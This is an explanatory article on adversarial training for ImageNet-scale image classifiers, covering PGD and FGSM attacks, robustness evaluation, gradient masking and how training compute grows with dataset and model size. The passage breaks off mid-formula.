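# The cost of adversarial training on ImageNet and whether its benefits hold on larger datasets

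## What are adversarial training and ImageNet scale?

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Throughout training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each input that most damages the model's answer, and the model then learns from the changed input paired with the correct answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the standard test for these classifiers. Its annual competition began in 2010, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions had taken part.

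One reason to want robust classifiers is that people may attack them, for instance by altering an explicit picture to get it past a content filter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give another reason that applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case is much more likely to find one.

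### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a photograph of a panda with an added pattern too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled the altered photograph a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still print the picture.

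The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower each number by up to four, so a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. In the panda example, each number changed by only about one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that so small a change can matter because its effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its $n$ inputs. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input shifts the sum by $w^\top \delta$. If every entry of $\delta$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as the matching weight, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute size of a weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size on ImageNet, has 150,528 values,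 so a budget of 4/255 can shift the sum by about 2,360 times the average absolute size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength has comparatively little effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same search with an attacker inserted into it:

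$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs come from. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that distribution or, in practice, over the training set. The network is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The change to the image is $\delta$, and the condition $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ limits its size to the budget $\epsilon$.

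The inner maximisation in the formula is the attack. With the weights held fixed, it finds the permitted change to each image that produces the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even on these worst-case images.

A good solution would amount to a guarantee, because if the worst loss within the budget is small for an image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it, even one found by a future attack. But nobody knows how to find the true worst case for a large network in reasonable time, because the loss has many separate peaks. Training therefore uses the most damaging change that a practical attack can find. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attacks which rely only on gradients will not find much higher peaks than theirs did, and the guarantee depends on that conjecture.

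The double bars in $\|\delta\|$ stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is the sense of "four levels" above. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of those changes. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker spreads a faint change over the whole picture, whereas an $\ell_1$ attacker can change a few pixels drastically as long as most of the others stay the same.

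### FGSM and PGD

To approximate the inner maximum, an attack uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to determine which way to push each pixel value. For every value in the image, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss and the rate at which the loss rises. Backpropagation computes this gradient, and the same procedure computes the weight updates in ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which uses the gradient once:

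$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. If the loss were linear in the image, this would be the worst case under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one after pixel values have moved by four levels.

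Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each. (It climbs the loss here, despite the name.) Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $x^0$ is usually a random point within the budget around the original image. The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces an image that has strayed outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the projection is plain clipping of each value $z$:

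$$\Pi(z) = \min\big(\max(z,\; x-\epsilon,\; 0),\; x+\epsilon,\; 1\big)$$

With a budget of four levels and steps of two, a random start might move the pixel value of 120 used earlier to 121. The first step moves it to 123. The second would take it to 125, but the projection pulls it back to 124. By the third step the rest of the image has changed too, so the gradient for this pixel may have switched sign, which would lower the value to 122. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 120 to 124 or 116 in a single step.

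For an $\ell_2$ limit the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks any change whose length exceeds ε.

PGD-K means PGD with K steps, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training runs the attack on a batch of images against the network's current weights, then uses the attacked images to update those weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean image and its attacked version equal weight in the loss, whereas the min-max objective counts only the attacked version.

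### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report it for every proposed defence, since a defence that severely lowers it may be no use to someone who rarely faces an attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, and for these norm budgets it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead publish the share of images still classified correctly under a particular attack. This is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may cause the classifier to get more images wrong.

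An attack that fails for a bad reason therefore produces a flattering number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how little this takes. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class, and the class with the highest score wins. Now multiply all the scores by 1,000. Every decision stays the same, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the probability $p_y$ that it gives the correct class is now extremely close to 1, and the other probabilities $p_i$ are extremely close to 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

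$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

and every coefficient in it is so near zero that the computer may round it to zero. PGD then never leaves its starting point. The measured robust accuracy goes up, though nobody has made the classifier any harder to fool.

This is a case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) made the problem notorious and set out ways of attacking defences that rely on gradient masking.

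Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack has to work from the model's outputs or a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues argue for white-box testing on the cryptographic principle that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its mechanism secret.

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's attempt at a test that leaves the person running it nothing to tune. It is a fixed set of four attacks:

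- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, one that stays the same when somebody rescales the scores, which deals with the trick above.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries out changes at random and uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

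Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should do worse than the attacks that do. If it breaks many additional images, gradient masking is a likely cause.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with zero gradients, random components, or an internal optimisation loop, since these features tend to make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness. If a stronger attack has lowered a model's robust accuracy further, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the field's most widely used standard benchmark, but says it has no ordinary, non-robust models for comparison, so readers can't use it to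 see how much clean accuracy the robust models lost.

The leaderboard also fixes the budgets, which matter as much as the attack. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. At a large enough ε, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so no classifier can be robust. Each model's robust accuracy falls between these two extremes as ε grows, and a robustness figure describes the model at only one ε. A claim of "60% robust accuracy" therefore needs a stated budget, because nearly any decent classifier has that accuracy at some ε.

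Budgets in different norms also can't be converted into each other. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, RobustBench uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, over three times the $\ell_2$ budget. But an attacker with the $\ell_2$ budget could shift a single value by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids, so robustness under one budget doesn't imply robustness under the other.

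All of these budgets are narrow compared with what a real attacker could do, such as rotating the picture. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the budgets, arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Resisting tiny changes is necessary for broader robustness but nowhere near sufficient.

### The datasets

Much of the early work on adversarial training used CIFAR-10. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives its size as 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. *A degree of image identification at sub-human scales could be possible* (2023) reports that 50,000 of these are for training and 10,000 are for testing. It also reports that ImageNet-1K, the version people mean when they just say "ImageNet", has 1,281,167 training images. At 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image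 holds 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

ImageNet-21K is the larger collection, and its size depends on how it has been cleaned. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) reports that the original has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, some with fewer than ten images. Removing the classes considered invalid leaves 12,358,688 images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses 14 million.

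Unlike ImageNet, web-scale datasets have no hand-made labels. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, collected images from web pages along with the alternative text in the page's code. They then removed poorly matched pairs using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, similarly filtered 12.8 billion pairs down to 1.4 billion to create DataComp-1B. Because these datasets have captions instead of classes, the $y$ in the min-max objective must be redefined before adversarial training can use them.

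| Dataset | Training images | Labels | Size relative to ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 classes | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,281,167 | 1,000 classes | 1 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.4 to 14.2 million | 11,221 to 21,841 classes | 10 to 11 |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | captions | about 320 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | captions | about 1,100 |

Dataset size and the amount of training are separate quantities. Gadre and colleagues measure the amount of training in samples seen, the number of images processed during training, counting repeats. At a fixed 12.8 billion samples seen, training goes through a dataset of 6.4 billion image-text pairs twice and one of 3.2 billion four times. A larger dataset therefore doesn't have to mean a longer training run, though in practice the two often grow together.

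Most research on adversarial training has used the small datasets at the top of that table. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) noted in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that the method had been studied extensively on low-resolution datasets like CIFAR-10, but that much less was known about ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) similarly criticized the focus on small models and tiny datasets. This raises two questions. How does the cost of adversarial training change as images, networks and datasets get bigger? And does robustness keep improving when the training set is hundreds or even a thousand times the size of ImageNet?

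## Why must attacks be generated afresh on every batch?

An attack finds the most damaging perturbation for a particular set of weights. Training changes the weights after every batch, so the attack must be run again for the next one. These repeated attacks account for most of the extra computation in adversarial training.

### One training iteration

Training goes through the dataset in batches, which are small groups of images, and adjusts the weights once per batch. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7, using a budget of eight levels and steps of two. Each iteration goes like this:

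1. Load a batch of images with their labels, and crop and flip the images at random.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. Run the seven PGD steps with the weights fixed. Each step takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which gives the gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Run the network forward and backward on the finished adversarial examples, this time to get the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
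5. Throw the adversarial examples away.

Training uses only one random start per batch. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in more, because each image gets a new start in the next epoch.

It isn't obvious that the weight update in step 4 lowers the worst-case loss. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, and the update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says that ignoring it is fine under certain conditions. If the loss is smooth and $\delta^*$ is the single worst perturbation for the weights $\theta$, then

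$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) = \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

where the right-hand side holds $\delta^*$ fixed. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't meet the conditions exactly. Their loss has kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily all the same.

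The theorem applies only to the perturbation that is worst for the current weights. Updating the weights on an outdated perturbation lowers the loss at a point that an attacker may no longer have reason to choose.

### Stored examples go stale

Attacks must be generated afresh because the model's weights change so much between one visit to an image and the next that a saved attack would be out of date. With 1,600 images per update, ImageNet training makes about 800 updates in that interval. Attacking the whole training set once and training on the saved images would take much less computation, but the model would be training on these outdated attacks.

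In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, then tested the final version on attacks computed against its own weights from earlier epochs. The final network classified attacks from early epochs almost as accurately as clean images. Attacks were much stronger only if they came from around the first cut in the learning rate or later, when the weights changed little.

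Over shorter periods, attacks lose little of their strength. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, attacked the weights from each of the three epochs just before a given point in training, then tried the same attacks on the current weights. The attacks did more than 93% as much damage to the current weights as to the old ones, whether measured by error rate or by loss. Attacks generated on separately trained copies of the network transferred less well.

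Zheng and colleagues used this to start each image's attack from its perturbation in the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch, accumulated over ten epochs, reached the same loss as 12 steps from scratch. Reusing perturbations saves some work, but the method still takes a new step on every batch. It also has to reset the perturbations periodically, because the weights change so fast early in training that perturbations from that period become useless. Random cropping shifts each image relative to its stored perturbation, so the method has to track and undo each shift.

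In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) added adversarial examples computed on other, already trained networks to the training data, so the examples didn't change as the new network learned. On ImageNet this made the new network more robust to attacks transferred from networks not used in its training, and one of their models won the first round of a 2017 competition on black-box defence. The method helped much less against white-box attacks; Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks.

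### One-step training on ImageNet

If every batch needs a new attack, the natural economy is to make the attack short. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried this on ImageNet at a time when most adversarial training used much smaller datasets. They trained Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, with an attack that takes one gradient step towards $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considers least likely:

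$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\, y_{LL})\big)$$

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the loss for a wrong class instead of raising it for the right one.

Training ran on 50 machines with 32 images each. On every machine, adversarial examples replaced half of the images, and each counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as a clean image. The budget varied at random from image to image, up to 16 levels, because networks trained with a fixed budget were robust only to that budget. The first 10,000 iterations used only clean images, which let Kurakin and colleagues reuse one partly trained network for many experiments. A full run took about 150,000 iterations.

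They then tested the network with one-step attacks and with two iterative attacks, one aimed at the least likely class and one that raised the loss for the true class. Both iterative attacks changed each pixel value by one level per step, taking 5 steps at a budget of 4 and 20 at a budget of 16. The table gives the share of test images the network classified correctly.

| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
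|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step attack, ε = 4 | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| One-step attack, ε = 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class, ε = 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class, ε = 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, true class, ε = 4 | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| Iterative, true class, ε = 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Judged by one-step attacks alone, the problem looks nearly solved, at a cost of 0.8 points of clean accuracy. Against iterative attacks, the training gained two points at best and lost almost three at worst. (The iterative results come from networks at 140,000 iterations, whose clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of the figures above.)

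Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, significantly lowered clean accuracy, and produced no robustness. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. A slightly deeper Inception model had indeed done better against one-step attacks, with 75.7% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4.

Less than a year later, Mądry and colleagues reported that multi-step training did work on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD-7, classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. They also found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. These results did not settle whether multi-step training could succeed on ImageNet.

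Kurakin and colleagues hoped that one-step training would still protect against attackers without access to the weights, but Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, soon showed that this was too optimistic. The hope rested on the finding that iterative attacks, though stronger, transferred poorly between networks. At a budget of 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with 13% of the iterative examples targeting the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues reasoned that an attacker without the weights would therefore have to use one-step attacks, which the training seemed to resist.

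### Label leaking and gradient masking

One-step training can go wrong in two ways. Kurakin and colleagues found the first, label leaking, when they trained and tested with FGSM. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 87.6% of attacked images at a budget of 4, so the attack was far from the worst case.

Their explanation is that FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the resulting change is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it didn't. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label, which is one reason they preferred to aim at the least likely class. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because those produce more varied perturbations.

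Avoiding the true label doesn't prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues argued that one-step training positively encourages it. The training makes the loss small on the one-step example $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, and there are two quite different ways to achieve this:

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

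On the left, the network is robust because no perturbation within the budget does much damage. On the right, damaging perturbations exist, but one gradient step doesn't find them because the loss curves so sharply around the original image that the gradient there poorly predicts the loss in the rest of the permitted region. Both cases give a low training loss, so the objective doesn't favour real robustness.

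Tramèr and colleagues tested Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network and found the second outcome. They compared the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, at 0.17 against 0.10, so they hadn't vanished, but they pointed in the wrong direction.

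Transferred attacks also revealed the gradient masking. As with Square Attack, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of it. At a budget of 16/256, a white-box one-step attack made the adversarially trained network misclassify 26.6% of images, while the same attack computed on an ordinary Inception v4 and transferred raised the error to 36.3%. Against an ordinary Inception v3, the white-box attack did far better than the transferred one, 69.6% against 43.8%. Tramèr and colleagues also built a stronger one-step attack by taking a small random step before computing the gradient, which moved the image out of the sharply curved region.

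Multi-step training makes masking harder, since the attack computes a new gradient at each point it reaches. Zheng and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 show how robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rises with the number of attack steps in training:

| Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 41.4% | 785 |
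| 5 | 85.2% | 43.6% | 1,140 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |

Going from one step to three added 19 points of robust accuracy, while going from five to ten added 3.5. Each extra step added about 177 minutes.

A single attack step can sometimes be enough. Mądry and colleagues noted that when the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Later researchers got one-step training to work, though it remains prone to a sudden collapse in robustness known as catastrophic overfitting. But for several years, the accepted approach was to use more steps despite the extra computation.

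### The cost multiplier

Published estimates differ on how much more compute an adversarial iteration takes than an ordinary one, partly because researchers count the backward pass in two ways.

The simpler convention treats an attack step as a full forward and backward pass, which is also what an ordinary iteration consists of. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reason this way. With K attack steps and one weight update, the iteration costs

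$$K + 1$$

times as much as an ordinary one.

The other convention looks inside the backward pass. Consider a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$. The forward pass computes $Wh$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the backward pass in ordinary training computes two things:

- $W^\top g$, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the previous layer needs
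- $g h^\top$, the gradient with respect to the weights, which the weight update needs

For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, each of the three products takes $mn$ multiplications. A backward pass therefore costs about two forward passes, and an ordinary iteration costs three. But an attack changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients. An attack step then costs two forward passes, one in each direction, and the multiplier is

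$$\frac{2K + 3}{3} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}$$

| Attack steps K | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 31 | 21 |

Measured training times give a rough check on both. The last column of the next table shows the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training time in the same experiment.

| Experiment | K | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
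| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues, WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The K + 1 rule overstates the cost in every row. Gupta and colleagues' times are below even the lower estimate. One likely reason is that ordinary training also spends time loading and cropping images, which the attack steps don't repeat.

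Both formulas assume that the two kinds of training run for the same number of iterations. In Zheng and colleagues' PGD-10 run, the attacks took 1,813 minutes and the weight updates took 214, which gives a multiplier of about 9.5. But ordinary training took only 55 minutes, so the adversarial run was about 37 times as long. Its weight updates alone took nearly four times as long as all of ordinary training, presumably because adversarial training needed more epochs to converge.

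### The TRADES loss

Many adversarial training runs use a loss called TRADES, which costs a little more per iteration. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed it to give explicit control over how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Training minimises the average of

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

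The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean image, whether or not the clean output was correct. Adversarial logit pairing, a related method, also compares the two outputs. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

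The attack in TRADES has to start from a slightly perturbed image, because at the clean image the model's two outputs, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image, are identical. Their difference is then at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to the image before the attack's first step.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, itemise what a TRADES iteration with ten attack steps costs. In units of one forward pass on the batch:

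| Part of the iteration | Cost |
|---|---|
| Clean forward pass, for the outputs that the attack compares against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each forward and backward without weight gradients | 20 |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images, with weight gradients | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary iteration takes the compute of 3 forward passes, so a total of 27 gives a multiplier of 9. Without the clean images the total would be 23, which gives the 7.7 in the earlier table. The clean images add the equivalent of four forward passes: one for the attack, one for the loss, and two for the longer backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a more efficient program could reduce the total to 26 by computing the clean outputs once and using them twice. Without that saving, their accounting gives a multiplier of (2K + 7)/3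 for K attack steps.

They also ran an automatic FLOP counter on their training program, and it gave the same figure of 27. FLOP counts leave out data loading and other delays, so they measure arithmetic better than training time. Zhang and colleagues themselves put the usual slowdown from adversarial training at more than ten times.

### The attack steps have to run in sequence

The attack on one image doesn't depend on the attack on another, so extra machines can share the images in a batch. Kurakin and colleagues split each batch across 50 machines. Shafahi and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used 53 graphics processors and Xie and colleagues used 128 of a newer model.

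The steps of a single attack can't run in parallel, because each step needs the gradient at the image that the previous step produced. The weight update has to wait for the last step, and the attack on the next batch has to wait for the weight update. With K = 10, every iteration is a chain of 11 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Over 150,000 iterations, the length of Kurakin and colleagues' runs, that would be 1.65 million sequential passes in each direction. Adding machines reduces the number of images each one processes per pass, but not the number of sequential passes.

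## How does the cost grow with the dataset and the model?

The multiplier compares one adversarial iteration with one ordinary iteration. The cost of a whole training run also depends on how much arithmetic the network does per image and on how many images it processes:

$$C = M \times 3F \times E D$$

$C$ is the total training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. $F$ is the compute for a forward pass on one image, so an ordinary forward and backward pass takes $3F$. $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the number of epochs, so $ED$ is the number of samples processed. $M$ is the multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary training and either $K+1$ or $1 + 2K/3$ for PGD-K, depending on how one counts the backward pass.

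### The cost of one image

Image classifiers such as ResNet-50 do nearly all their arithmetic in convolutions, which slide small filters over a grid of values. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) gives the forward cost of one such layer as

$$2 \, k^2 \, c_{\text{in}} \, c_{\text{out}} \, h \, w$$

where the filters are $k$ values wide and high, the grid is $h$ by $w$, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of channels going in and coming out. (A channel is one value stored at every position on the grid.) The 2 is there because each multiplication comes with an addition.

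A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 channels in and out, and a 56 by 56 grid takes 231 million FLOPs. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples this to 925 million. Doubling the number of channels throughout the network does the same, because both $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ double. Adding a second identical layer only doubles the computation. The wider layer also has four times as many weights, but a higher resolution doesn't change the number of weights, so the parameter count doesn't reflect the extra computation it requires.

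A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. At that patch size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, and one of 112 by 112 gives 49. Most of the arithmetic handles each token separately, so it grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The attention step compares every token with every other, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the number of tokens, but it accounts for only about 4% of the total with 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Doubling the image's height and width therefore takes slightly more than four times as much arithmetic in a vision transformer too.

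A network can need a lot of compute even when the images are small. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) puts a forward pass on CIFAR-10 at 10.5 billion FLOPs for WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 billion for the larger WideResNet-70-16. WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers at ten times the standard width, is a common choice for adversarial training. It uses more compute per image than ResNet-50 does on the much larger images of ImageNet, because ResNet-50 reduces the resolution in its first few layers.

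### The ResNet-50 example

Published operation counts for a ResNet-50 forward pass differ by a factor of two. The machine-learning library PyTorch lists 4.09 "GFLOPS", or 4.09 billion operations, but *ResRep* (2020) notes that this figure counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Counting them separately gives about 8.2 billion FLOPs. *AIPerf* (2020) counted layer by layer and got 7.8 billion for the forward pass and 15.2 billion for the backward pass, close to the usual assumption that a backward pass takes twice as many operations.

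If a forward pass takes 8.2 billion FLOPs per image, ordinary training takes 24.6 billion for the forward and backward passes together. Training for 90 epochs on ImageNet-1K processes about 115 million samples. The table compares that run with one epoch on 1.3 billion images, using the same network and resolution.

| Training run | Samples seen | Ordinary | PGD-3, M = K + 1 | PGD-3, M = 1 + 2K/3 |
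|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 90 epochs | 115 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.3 billion images, one pass | 1.3 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The second dataset is about 1,000 times as large as ImageNet, but training on it takes only 11 times as much compute, because that run uses each image about once while the ImageNet run uses each image 90 times. Ninety passes over the larger dataset with PGD-3 would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs at the higher multiplier.

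The dataset alone is a poor predictor of how much compute adversarial training takes. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained took more than 10²¹ FLOPs, around a hundred times as many as the PGD-3 run on ImageNet. Their network was much larger than ResNet-50, they used ten attack steps, and they trained on 500 million samples, most of them images made by a generative model.

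### A constant factor on a growing bill

The multiplier $M$ doesn't depend on the dataset size $D$. If the number of samples doubles, ordinary and adversarial training both take twice the compute, so their ratio stays the same. The difference between them also doubles, since it equals $(M-1) \times 3F \times ED$. With the higher multiplier, this difference is 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in the ImageNet example and 9.6 × 10¹⁹ for the 1.3 billion images. On a fixed compute budget, a laboratory that switches from ordinary training to PGD-3 has to process about a quarter as many images, or use a network that needs about a quarter of the compute per image.

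All this assumes that the number of attack steps stays the same. Adding more images of the same kind gives no obvious reason to increase it, but the number needed does depend on the training recipe. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested this on ImageNet with a budget of 16 levels. When they trained only on attacked images, cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered robust accuracy from 39.2% to 35.9%. When they mixed in an equal number of clean images, the same cut lowered it from 20.9% to about zero.

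Costs rise faster if the network grows along with the dataset. For their CIFAR-10 runs, which used the TRADES loss with ten attack steps, Bartoldson and colleagues found that

$$C \approx 7822 \, N D$$

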